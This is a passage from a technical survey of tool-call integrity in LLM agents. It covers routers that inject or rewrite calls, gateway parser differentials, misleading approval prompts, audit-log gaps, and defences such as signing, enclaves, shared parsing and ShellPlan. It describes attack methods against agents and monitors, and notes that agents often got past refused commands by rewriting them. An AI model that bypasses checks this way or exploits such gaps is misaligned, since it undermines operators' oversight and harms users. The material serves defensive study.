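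Four of the relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools. This could happen even with an honest operator if the relay dropped the setting while converting the request. None of the relays returned such calls when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The relays may have added hidden instructions or just counted tokens differently, and a customer can't determine which. Wu and colleagues recommend that the client's own software enforce tool permissions, which would stop a disabled tool from running whatever caused the call.

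### What altered calls do to coding tasks

Fu and colleagues studied what happens after a router delivers an altered call. They recorded coding agents working on three real software problems, then replayed the same provider responses with one harmful call inserted. The 400 harmful calls covered malicious commands, buggy code, data theft and compromised software packages. In the crudest version, the harmful call replaced the whole response. In subtler versions, the router also rewrote the model's explanation to match the call.

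None of the four agents blocked an inserted call in any mode tested, including modes meant to be more careful. One agent has a planning mode in which it should only read files, but this limit is just an instruction to the model, so it doesn't stop a call inserted after the model has answered. In other modes, a second model reviews risky calls, but the review request went through the same router. An operator who uses an AI guard should therefore connect it directly to its provider. The study didn't test the mode in which a person confirms each action, so it doesn't show whether human approval would block these calls.

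The tampering was hard to notice from the results. The share of tasks the agent completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

Two additional defences helped somewhat. A list of permitted websites and software packages stopped between 31% and 44% of the harmful calls. A reviewing model with a direct connection stopped between 39% and 64%, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. The reviewer missed some calls because it never received those that edited existing files, which made up 49 of the 400.

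Liu and colleagues had tested a similar list, which blocked every injected command and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. All their samples involved downloads or package installations, which such a list covers, but many of Fu and colleagues' calls involved neither. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the list, every attack got past it.

### Compromised gateway software

A company that runs its own gateway avoids dishonest operators but still depends on the gateway's code. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in the main public registry for Python packages. Fu and colleagues report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Malicious code inside a gateway could also have rewritten every tool call, although neither Fu and colleagues nor *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that it did.

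LiteLLM has also had ordinary security flaws. One, which the developers fixed in August, let any user with an account make the gateway send the company's provider keys to an outside address. The gateway checked requests for forbidden settings, but its list was incomplete, and it didn't check settings nested inside other fields, even though the code that acted on the request used them.

### When an honest gateway changes a call

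Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway that can forward calls to MCP servers, had a flaw that could alter a call even if every operator was honest. GitHub's advisory on the flaw, *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026), describes a setup where another proxy checks each message before the gateway receives it. If a message contained ambiguous JSON that parsers handle differently, the gateway could read it differently from the proxy. The gateway then wrote a new message containing only its own reading and sent that to the tool server. In the researchers' test, the proxy approved a harmless call, but the server ran a forbidden tool.

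The new message was valid and unambiguous, so even a strict parser on the server would not have rejected it. Envoy AI Gateway rewrote the message after the check, whereas HTTP-Normalizer, the proxy from the firewall study *WAFFLED*, rewrites messages before the firewall checks them. If *t* is the rewriting and *b* the original message, the executor receives *t*(*b*) in either order. A guard behind the rewriter also checks *t*(*b*), but a guard in front of it checks *b*.

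Version 0.6.0 of the gateway fixed the flaw. GitHub rates its severity as moderate, while GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) scores it 3.7 out of 10. That low score is reasonable for a gateway on its own, but it understates the danger for a company whose only policy check comes before the gateway. The advisory recommends matching field names exactly, rejecting unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol reserves, and not rewriting messages unnecessarily.

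The malicious routers in Liu and colleagues' test used the simpler method of openly replacing a call. As Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, a guard behind such a router reads the replacement and can deny it, whereas an ambiguous message can lead the guard to approve one call while a different one runs. Proof of where a call came from would expose a dishonest router, but preventing this mismatch at an honest gateway requires a stricter parser. An operator who doesn't trust a router needs both, because the router could also send ambiguous messages on purpose.

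### Responses signed by the provider

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, so that an agent can verify a tool call before running it. They knew of no major provider that did this. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) sets out such a scheme, modelled on the signatures that show which organization sent an email. The provider signs the response together with the model's name, the time, a hash of the request and a random value chosen by the client. The random value prevents a router from reusing an old response. The client verifies the signature with a public key that it gets separately from the response.

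A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's key signed this exact content at about that time. It doesn't prove that the named model wrote the response or that the call is safe. The client can use the hash to detect whether a router has changed the request, but Flores has the client report the change without refusing the response, because many routers add instructions for legitimate reasons. Signatures also can't stop a router from copying secrets, because the router reads them before the provider signs anything.

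Signing takes little computation, at one or two signatures per response. Coordination is the larger burden, because providers have to publish their keys and declare whether they sign everything. Without that declaration, a router could remove a signature unnoticed. In a streamed response, the signature over the content comes last, so an agent must wait for it before running a tool call. Each provider also has to specify which parts of its stream the signature covers, and tool calls would be unprotected if they were left out. The proposal is an individual draft with no standing as an Internet standard.

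Translation breaks such a signature even when the router is honest. Suppose a provider signs the cancellation of reservation 00417 in Anthropic's format, and the router converts it to OpenAI's. The call means the same thing, but its bytes have changed, so verification fails. The router could sign its translation, but that would prove only that the router wrote it. It could instead send the signed original along with the translation, but the agent would need its own translator to compare the two, and could then translate the original itself.

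Signing the meaning of a call instead of its bytes may not solve this, because the provider and the agent would each have to compute the same canonical form. Flores rejects this approach because one correct program could accept a valid signature that another correct program rejects. A router might also alter a message so that the verifier still recovers the signed values while the executor reads different ones, a known weakness of signed XML documents.

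### Gateways in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues let clients verify the router without any help from the provider. Their system, AEGIS, is unrelated to the interception layer of the same name described earlier. It handles messages inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the operator can't read or alter. The hardware signs a hash of the code loaded there. A small program on the client's machine compares this hash with the hash of published, audited source code, and sends nothing until the two match. The encrypted connection then ends inside the enclave, while logins, billing and the choice of account remain outside.

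The enclave forwards every byte unchanged and contacts only providers on a fixed list. In tests, known kinds of router attack worked against an ordinary router but failed against this one. A small request took about 6 milliseconds longer and a 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer, while a model needs about a second to respond. Clients have to audit each new version of the trusted code or rely on someone else's audit. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

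Attestation proves which code ran, not that the code is correct. This is enough to show that a message is unchanged if the code only forwards bytes, but if the code translates, the client learns only that a particular translator handled the message. An attested version of the flawed Envoy AI Gateway would have passed the hardware check and still sent the wrong call. A translator is also harder to audit. By one count, Xie and colleagues' trusted code has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative, which transforms messages inside its enclave and also handles payments.

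For these reasons their router doesn't translate, which removes some of the benefits of having a router. The agent has to support each provider's own format, and the company can't apply rules to the content of calls at the router because the operator no longer sees that content. Developers who want a single format can put the translator in the agent's software, where it runs after the client has verified the original response, but they would then have to update it on every machine instead of in one gateway.

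## What do audit logs and human approvers see?

An operator who suspects that a gateway or framework changed a call will normally check the audit log, the record of what the agent did. But a log entry contains only one component's reading of the call. Suppose the guard approves the cancellation of reservation 00417, and the executor drops the zeros and cancels 417. If the guard writes the log, the entry will show that the agent asked to cancel 00417 and that the guard approved it. Both are true, but an auditor who relies on the entry will wrongly conclude that the customer who lost reservation 417 is mistaken.

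A proxy in front of the flawed Envoy AI Gateway would similarly have logged the harmless call it approved. Transcripts that record only the model's version of a call have led evaluators to blame the model for changes made later.

### What a standard log entry contains

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still marked as under development in the April 2026 version, specify what to record when an agent runs a tool:

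| Information | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Kind of operation | Required |
| Kind of error | Required if the operation failed |
| Tool name | Recommended |
| Call ID, tool type and description | Recommended if available |
| Arguments | Only if the operator opts in |
| Result | Only if the operator opts in |

By default, such a log would show that `cancel_reservation` ran, but not which reservation it cancelled. Leaving out arguments and results is reasonable because they can contain private data and take up a lot of space. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference in the log. Logging software may also shorten long messages.

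If the operator opts in, logging can add another translation. The conventions call for the arguments as a structured object, so logging code that has only the text should try to parse it. Parsing makes the log easier to search, but the parser may drop a repeated field or the last digits of a large number. The log entry could then differ from both the guard's reading and the executor's.

The conventions list no field for a guard's decision on the call. The result field contains whatever the tool returned, which may also be wrong. For example, some of the MCP servers described earlier reported success after changing a value.

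### Why a tamper-evident log can still be wrong

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from each entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ).

If someone edits an old entry, its hash and the hashes of all later entries no longer match. If the hashes are calculated with a secret key, an intruder without the key can't recompute the chain. But the chain protects whatever the software originally wrote, whether or not it was accurate.

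OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose allowlist flaws were described earlier, also had a flaw in its approval process. According to OSV's *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr* (2026), a command on Windows could run with additional arguments while the approval text and the audit text showed only a harmless command. A hash chain would have preserved the incomplete text without revealing the omission, and an auditor who compared the log with the approval would have found that they matched.

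*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten agent runtimes and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The runtimes generally store an approval as an unsigned flag. This finding comes from reading the runtimes' programming interfaces, and developers could add signed records themselves.

The paper's own system, ASU, has the user's phone sign a hash of the exact call, which proves that the phone approved that call. However, the user sees the call on a web page, which is separate from the part of the phone that signs, so a dishonest page could show one call and obtain a signature for another. In the formal analysis, an outsider can then still verify what the phone signed, but can't infer that the user knowingly approved it.

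### The approval prompt as a translation

Few people can judge a call from its raw JSON, so an approval prompt turns it into a short description. The person then acts as a guard, with the text on the screen as the canonical record. That description can fail to match the action for three different reasons:

| Cause | Example with a cancellation |
|---|---|
| Two readings of one input | The prompt shows 00417, and the executor cancels 417 |
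| Omission | The prompt leaves out a cancellation fee |
| Change after approval | Cancellation was free when the customer approved it, but now costs $200 |

OpenClaw's developers have several times patched flaws in which the command shown or approved could differ from the one that ran. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) described a flaw in which the approval used a tidied version of the command while the execution used the original. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) reported that the approval prompt could shorten a very long command although the whole command would run. GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) described a third flaw, in which OpenClaw could approve one form of a command and then rebuild it differently for execution.

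Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, trace four other OpenClaw approval flaws to inconsistencies between what the software displays and what it executes. They compare these flaws to a classic operating-system problem in which something changes between a check and its use. The comparison fits changes after approval better than it fits the other two causes, differing interpretations and omissions. If two components read the same text differently, nothing has to change in between, and repeating the check just before execution would produce the same wrong reading. Shortening the time between approval and execution doesn't fix an omission either, because the missing information was never on the screen.

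The repairs seem to have improved OpenClaw considerably. Kodathala and colleagues reviewed the code of an October version and found that its approval card makes invisible characters visible, limits the length of the text and hides secrets. No other runtime in the audit supplied a card with the first two protections. A length limit is useful only if the card clearly marks what it has cut, as the July flaw showed. ASU's card adds a warning and a control to show the full value.

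Even a complete and accurate display of a command can omit its effect. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, had a coding agent record changes with an approved `git commit` command. The project contained a hook, a small program that Git starts automatically, which added other changed files first. In nine of 20 runs, the command also saved an edit that the approval didn't cover, although the command was identical to the approved one every time. Wang planted the hook, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary projects, but such hooks are a common convention.

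Changes after approval are a particular problem for browser agents because web pages keep updating. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten browser agents on pages that changed between the agent's observation and its action. For example, a ticket price might rise above the user's limit before the agent clicks "buy". All ten acted on outdated information in some tests.

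The researchers then made one agent check for changes to the page just before each action. This reduced its failures from all 14 test cases to none. The page could still change during a remaining gap of about 0.13 seconds, and the check also pauses the agent when a harmless advertisement loads. The study examined the seconds a model takes to produce an action, but waiting for a person's approval creates the same kind of gap, usually a longer one.

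### The Verifiable Action Card

A browser agent's approval prompt often repeats the label of the button the agent is about to click. The website sets that label, so a button with a harmless label can submit a payment. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) presents a prompt that takes its information from the pending action instead.

Before the agent clicks a button, trusted code inspects the button and the form around it. The code determines from the form's structure whether the click would submit something, and reads the destination, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload. It then compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction. If the user never mentioned them, or asked only for information, the code marks the action as high-risk. The approval card appears in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter, and "Deny" is the default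 choice.

When the user approves, the software stores the recipient and the amount. As the request leaves the browser, the software compares its recipient and amount with the stored values, ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization and number formatting. If either value has changed, the software stops the request and shows a new card. This catches a page that changes the recipient after the approval. But the comparison is itself a small normalization step, and a rule that ignored too much, such as a decimal point, would treat different amounts as equal.

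The tests used 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on local web pages. These are the combined results from 293 trials with five models:

| Approval method | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, without marking web content as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

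The card never caused a legitimate task to fail, and it needed no extra model calls. But the approver in these trials was a program that, when given the card, denied every action the software had marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore means that the software flagged or stopped every attack that reached it, and the trials don't show how many people would heed the warning. Some of the difference between 72% and 0% may come from the warning, which the ordinary prompt didn't have, though Irshad and colleagues attribute all of it to the accuracy of the description.

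Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers, showing them either the agent's own description of an action or ASU's card, which the software builds from the call. The models refused 30% of the attacks when shown the description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the description. Placeholder text in the test cards caused most of these refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%.

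### What people notice

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested people. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The approval prompt correctly names the file and the recipient, but the approver also needs to know where the file's contents came from.

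The study had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact arguments, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
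| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The summary's additional benefit is uncertain; the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary. The summaries were correct by design, but a real system would sometimes miss the connection between steps and show a reassuring summary.

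A browser game provides much more data, but under less controlled conditions. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

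Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that tried to access files outside the task, such as stored passwords. They did worst on commands that start a script by name, approving three such commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent data out or ran external code. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, but many players evidently didn't read them or didn't recognize the danger.

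These rates can't be applied to real work. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew it. Threats are rare at work, so people have less reason to stay alert and may miss more of them. But developers usually have no countdown, know their own projects and have something to lose, which could make them more careful. The comparison between kinds of command is more useful than the overall rate, and it suggests that a prompt should show both a script's name and what it will do.

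### What a log should hold

A useful log needs the call that the approver accepted, the call that the executor or tool received, and the effect that followed. For the cancellation at the start of this section, an entry might look like this:

```json
{"call_id": "call_82",
 "approved": {
   "tool": "cancel_reservation",
   "arguments": "{\"reservation_id\": \"00417\", \"notify\": true}",
   "shown": "Cancel reservation 00417 and email the customer"},
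 "received": {"reservation_id": 417, "notify": true},
 "effect": {"cancelled": ["417"], "emails_sent": 1}}
```

The log entry keeps the approved arguments in their original text because parsing them could remove evidence of a discrepancy. It also keeps the text shown to the approver, so an auditor can check whether the prompt omitted anything. Comparing the approved call with the received call reveals the lost zeros.

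Each part of the record should come from the component that observed it. The tool server can record what it received, and the reservation system can record which booking it cancelled. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which an append-only log holds every decision, execution and receipt. An approval applies only to the exact bytes approved and works only once, and the executor itself records its use.

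The Git example shows that the first two parts aren't enough. Wang tested a defence that ties an approval to seven recorded details, including the tool, the arguments and the session. The defence made no significant difference in that case because all seven details matched and only the effect was wrong.

Records of observed effects also have gaps. A monitor may not detect that a program read a file, and some effects appear only after the log entry is complete. *Shall We Approve?* therefore instructs its approving model not to treat the absence of an observed network connection as proof of safety. Auditors should likewise not treat an empty effects field as proof that an action was safe.

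Recording all this takes more space and exposes more private data than OpenTelemetry's default. An operator can keep the full content in a separate store with restricted access and put only a reference and a hash in the main log. The hash lets an auditor detect any later change to the stored content.

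## Which designs make the checked call the one that runs?

Logging both the approved call and the received call reveals a mismatch only after the action. To prevent mismatches, developers have to make the executor act on the same result that the guard approved. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared five designs that might achieve this. In their tests, the attacker knew which design was in use and chose the inputs most likely to defeat it.

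### Where five designs parse the call

Suppose someone alters a cancellation request in transit so that it contains two reservation numbers, the customer's own followed by a stranger's. The guard's parser keeps the first number, and the executor's parser keeps the last.

With strict validation, the guard checks the arguments against the schema. The call passes because the number that the guard's parser kept is a string, as the schema requires. The executor then parses the original text and cancels the stranger's reservation.

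A provider's strict mode applies earlier, while the model is generating its output. It makes that output match the schema, but it doesn't prevent a gateway from changing the text later or a malicious tool server from supplying the schema.

A guard can also parse the text with two different parsers and reject the call if the results differ. This catches the altered cancellation if one parser keeps the first number and the other keeps the last. But the executor still parses the original text with its own parser, and if that parser has a quirk that neither of the guard's parsers shares, the comparison won't detect it.

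In another design, the guard parses the call once, checks the result and forwards the original text, like a gateway that only inspects calls. The executor then parses that text itself and cancels whichever reservation its own parser returns, however careful the guard's parser is.

In a shared parse, one component parses the original text once. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in that schema's defaults. The guard checks the result, and the executor runs that same result without reading the original text.

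In the other four designs, the guard applies its policy to *g*(*b*), where *b* is again the original text, while the executor carries out *e*(*b*). A shared parse has one parser *p* and one step *k* that keeps the approved fields. The guard evaluates *P*(*k*(*p*(*b*))), and the executor runs *k*(*p*(*b*)), so both work with the same call. The parser may still choose a value that the model didn't intend, but if it keeps the stranger's number, the guard checks that number and can deny the call.

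The researchers first tried four small scenarios. Two used repeated names, one used a disguised name, and one used an escaped word that a raw-text filter misses:

| Design | Who parses the original text | Scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strict validation | Guard and executor | None |
| Provider's strict mode | Guard and executor | Not tested; it acts before the alteration |
| Parse twice and compare | Guard twice, then executor | Two or three, depending on the parsers |
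| Parse once, forward the original | Guard and executor | None |
| Shared parse | One component, once | All four |

Comparing two parsers can't catch the escaped word, because both decode it correctly and the filter uses neither result.

The researchers also generated 7,412 inputs by combining unusual names, values and numbers. They paired a guard that keeps the first copy of a repeated name with an executor that keeps the last. Without a defence, 361 inputs made the executor run the attacker's action. Of these, 352 still worked under strict validation, and all 361 still worked when the original was forwarded after a single parse. None worked with the shared parse, and the result was the same with the other guards and executors they tried.

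The 361 inputs are about 5% of the total, but this isn't an attack's success rate. Most of the inputs make no difference to this pair of parsers, and a real attacker would send only those that do.

The shared parse blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls that commercial models had written for four tools. In 200 of them, it filled in a default that the model had omitted. This suggests it would block fewer than 0.3% of similar calls, but four tools are a narrow sample. The tested version also doesn't process schema alternatives, such as those of the bank's transfer tool. It doesn't check types either, so a number in quotation marks could still reach a tool that converts it after the check.

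### What each part of the shared parse contributes

To find out which parts matter, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Test | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | 7,412 crafted inputs | 48, on one executor |
| Dropping them inside nested objects | The same inputs, nested | 48, on one executor |
| Decoding JSON text inside an argument | The same inputs, inside a string | 100 to 148, on three executors |
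| Decoding JSON text inside an argument | 154 strings that models had copied | All 154 |
| Seal | 14 calls altered after the check | All 14, on five of six executors |
| Seal | 18 attempts to forge a result | 16 |

Keeping only approved fields also helps when the guard and the tool server have different schemas under the same name. The researchers replayed 190 calls in which a model had filled in a field that only the malicious server's schema declared. The shared parse removed the field each time, so no user data leaked. The server rejected the shortened calls because its schema required the field, which at least made the failure visible.

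Decoding nested text matters for tools that take JSON text as an argument. The operator must mark those arguments in the approved schema, and the shared parse then decodes them with the rest of the call.

The seal is a short code that the guard computes from the approved call, the call's ID and a secret key it shares with the executor. It is needed only when the guard and the executor are separate programs. Before parsing anything, the executor recomputes the code and rejects the call if the codes don't match. The executor runs the call only under that ID and seals the result the same way, so neither an approval nor a result can be attached to a different call. With this protection, the forbidden call never ran in the earlier test with confused IDs.

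A seal doesn't protect against someone who has the key. An attacker could also resend a sealed call while it is still valid, unless the executor keeps a list of the calls it has already run.

### Canonical JSON

A guard and a tool in the same program can share the call as an object in memory. If they run in separate programs, the approved call has to be sent as text, and the executor must parse it again. The second parse is harmless only if the text can be parsed in only one way.

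Canonical JSON is a fixed way of writing each value. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one version. Suppose two programs write the same group booking differently:

```json
{ "seats": 9.0, "city": "K\u00f6ln" }
```

```json
{"city": "Köln",   "seats": 9}
```

Both have the same canonical form:

```json
{"city":"Köln","seats":9}
```

The canonical form has no spaces between elements, sorts the field names, writes numbers in one standard way and uses escapes only where JSON requires them. It keeps list items in their original order, because that order can affect meaning.

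Rundgren and colleagues allow only data that fits I-JSON, Bray's stricter profile of JSON, which forbids repeated names. A program that finds a forbidden value, such as an invalid character, must stop with an error.

Canonical JSON still leaves some ambiguity. It doesn't merge the two Unicode spellings of é, so a file system may treat two names that differ in the JSON as the same name. It can also change large integers. The canonical form of 2⁶⁸ is 295147905179352830000, which is 4,144 more than the exact value. A parser that uses floating-point numbers recovers 2⁶⁸, while one that keeps every digit gets the larger number. The remedy, as in I-JSON, is to send such numbers as text.

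The standard is informational and is mainly meant for signing data that is sent in its original form. The sender signs the canonical version, and the receiver recomputes it to verify the signature. For tool calls, this is risky if the executor then parses the original separately. Sending the canonical text itself, which Rundgren and colleagues mention as an option, is safer.

A signature over ambiguous text isn't enough, because signing *b* doesn't change *R*(*b*), the set of results the standard allows. Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) describes such a failure in signed XML, where the verification software and the application extracted different email addresses from the same validly signed message.

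Latacora suggests attaching the exact bytes that the sender signed, so that two programs don't have to compute the same canonical form. The sealed shared parse combines both ideas. The guard writes the approved call in canonical form to remove ambiguity, then seals those bytes so that no one can reintroduce it. The executor parses only the sealed bytes.

Developers can also define their own canonical form, but this works reliably only while the same program writes and verifies it. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a system that sorts field names and signs the result, but cautions that these conventions have not been demonstrated as a standard across programming languages. If a second program formats a number differently, the hashes won't match and the system will reject legitimate calls.

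### Approval systems that run a stored call

Other developers have built similar designs for human approval. The approval gateway ASU, by Kodathala and colleagues, converts each call into a canonical record under a closed schema, with shell commands represented as lists of arguments. The gateway stores the record, asks the user to approve it, and executes the stored record instead of whatever the agent sends next. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway refuses it.

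ASU also normalizes values, for example by lowercasing email addresses. The gateway executes the same normalized version it checks. Normalizing would be dangerous in a guard that forwards the original call. For a call that needs approval, the gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process the request and another 3.4 to verify the approval, not counting network time or the time a person needs to decide.

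Existing agent software often doesn't guarantee that the checked call is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this property in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, another party or piece of code could still change what would run after the call was approved, and a fifth resisted only some of these changes.

*Agenra* (2026) presents an authorization language with a formally verified core. Each protected call requires a single-use permit that matches its exact operation and arguments. A failed call also uses up its permit, so the agent needs a new approval to retry. One implementation compares hashes of the calls, while another compares the calls' structures directly, so it doesn't have to assume that different calls always have different hashes.

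### Running a shell command without a shell

All of these designs can deliver a shell command intact, but if the tool then passes it to a shell, the shell parses it again. Li built ShellPlan to remove that second parse.

ShellPlan accepts a restricted part of Bash and compiles the command into a plan, a structure that lists the programs, their arguments, the files they read or write and the operators that connect them. The earlier command that saves a booking and then cancels it would give a plan like this:

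```
If step 1 succeeds, run step 2:
  1. reservations | show   | $ID    (output to booking.txt)
  2. reservations | cancel | $ID
```

The guard checks this plan, not the text. It checks whether the policy allows each program, its options and its number of arguments, and which files the command would write. When the plan runs, ShellPlan replaces `$ID` with its value and checks the resulting arguments again. It then passes the program's name and the list of arguments directly to the operating system. If ShellPlan can't compile a command or the policy doesn't allow it, ShellPlan runs nothing and refers the command to a person.

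Removing the shell wouldn't stop an allowed program from overwriting a file, so ShellPlan also contains specifications for 20 common programs. Each specification lists permitted uses and excludes everything else. Before running Git, ShellPlan inspects the project's Git settings, because some of them can start other programs. ShellPlan has no specification for `reservations`, so the travel company would have to write one. A read-only policy would also block writing `booking.txt`.

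Li proves that once ShellPlan admits a command, it starts only programs that are in the plan and have passed the checks, apart from a few fixed read-only tests of its own. It never gives any of the command's text to a shell. Li also proves a limit on which files a command can change, but this proof assumes that the 20 programs behave as specified and that the software and settings outside the project are trustworthy.

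To test the first assumption, Li examined 1,213 options and found no case where ShellPlan and the program differed on whether an option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine. Two rounds of auditing uncovered 14 security flaws in earlier versions of ShellPlan, so replacing the shell's parser doesn't automatically make a system safer.

The version Li evaluated admitted none of the 4,174 test attacks and none of 207 further attacks that came from several language models.

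### The cost compared with an AI guard

Li compared ShellPlan with other checks by giving each of ten models nine attack tasks and ten ordinary tasks. Every check had the same permissions to enforce, and nobody was available to approve a refused command. The AI guard was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose language model that Li accessed over the network.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 100) | Ordinary tasks with a refusal | Median checking time per task |
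|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Text checker from one coding agent | 56 | 84 | 14 | 2.11 ms |
| AI guard | 6 | 87 | 16 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 54 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan was thousands of times faster than the AI guard and stopped the six attacks that the guard missed, but agents completed 13 fewer ordinary tasks with it. Speed alone isn't a strong reason to choose ShellPlan, because the guard's six seconds per task may be acceptable when an agent works unattended for an hour, while a refused command can end the task. A different guard model might also be faster or miss fewer attacks.

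Much of the drop in completed runs with ShellPlan came from four ordinary tasks whose instructions deliberately asked for shell features that it doesn't support. Agents completed 25 of 40 runs of these tasks with ShellPlan and all 40 without a check. On the other 60 runs, they completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without a check.

ShellPlan's effect on task completion also depended on how well the agents could find another way to do the task. The six strongest models completed all 36 of their standard runs with or without ShellPlan, often by rewriting a refused command. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 ordinary runs with it and 33 without it. An operator who uses a small model to save money would therefore lose much more work by adding this protection.

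Li got a more realistic picture of ShellPlan's coverage by testing it on recorded work by other agents, and fixed the test protocol before running any of the commands. In 48 records from one set of programming tasks, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In 12 records from another agent, it admitted none of 108, because that agent begins every command by changing the directory. Directory changes and one program that numbers lines caused 198 of the 221 refusals in the two sets, so adding support for both would probably increase coverage a lot.

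ShellPlan's coverage of commands that change files is much narrower. Even with a policy that allowed writing in the project, it permitted at most four of 20 test changes to ordinary files, so a coding agent would need a separate editing tool with its own check. If the operator also allows a program that runs the project's tests, the proof about file changes no longer applies to what those tests do.

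Running commands without Bash also risks accidentally changing what they do. ShellPlan gave exactly the same results as Bash for all 343 distinct commands that Li could compare from the programming records. But in a separate collection, one command printed the wrong text without reporting an error, because ShellPlan hadn't passed input to a nested command. No forbidden action ran, but an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from the output.

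The two kinds of guard could complement each other, since an AI guard can take into account what the user asked for and ShellPlan can't. An operator might require both to approve every command. Letting the AI guard overrule ShellPlan's refusals would be less safe, because the refused commands would have to run in an ordinary shell, which would bring back the second parse.

### Approved calls that are still harmful

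A call that runs exactly as checked can still do harm if circumstances change after the check. For example, a cancellation that was free when approved may carry a fee by the time it runs.

Fernandez (2026) proves in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* that checking first and acting later can't guarantee an action is still permissible when it runs. In the proof, the guard approves an action in a state where it is permissible, another process changes the state so that the action becomes forbidden, and the approved action then runs. A better policy doesn't help, because the guard can't know about a change that hasn't happened yet. The result applies wherever other processes can act between the check and the action. Asking a person for approval doesn't solve the problem, because the state can still change after the person answers.

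Fernandez proposes making the decision and the action one indivisible step, for example with a database transaction. The travel company could let the agent specify the highest fee the customer accepts. The reservation system would then compare this limit with the current fee in the same transaction that cancels the booking.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a more general check for gateways that a company runs in front of its own application. Before approval, the gateway takes a snapshot *W*(*t*, *x*) of whatever matters for tool *t* with arguments *x*, such as the version number of a record. It writes the snapshot in canonical JSON, a step denoted *C*, and computes the hash

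*w* = *H*(*C*(*W*(*t*, *x*))).

Just before execution, the gateway computes the hash again and refuses the call if the hash has changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the approval to pay an invoice lapses if the company blocks the vendor in the meantime. Fernandez's proof implies that a short gap remains between the second check and the action, unless both belong to the same transaction.

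A call can also be wrong from the beginning. If an email tells the agent to forward a customer's files and the agent obeys, a shared parse will deliver that call unchanged. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists conditions that a secure agent would have to meet: its actions come from the user's instructions, its data goes only where the user permits, its reasoning serves the user's goals, and its tools do only what they are supposed to do. An exact match between the approved call and the executed one doesn't establish any of these.

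Some guards therefore check where the parts of a call came from. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that requires authority for the important values in a call as well as for the call itself, so text from a web page can't choose the recipient of a payment. Hossain and colleagues, who studied the agent that sent raw invoices to an auditor, also built a monitor that tracks where data comes from. When the monitor could block actions, far fewer unsafe actions ran. Such systems still need the shared parse, since without it the executor may use a recipient whose origin was never checked.

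### How strong the evidence is

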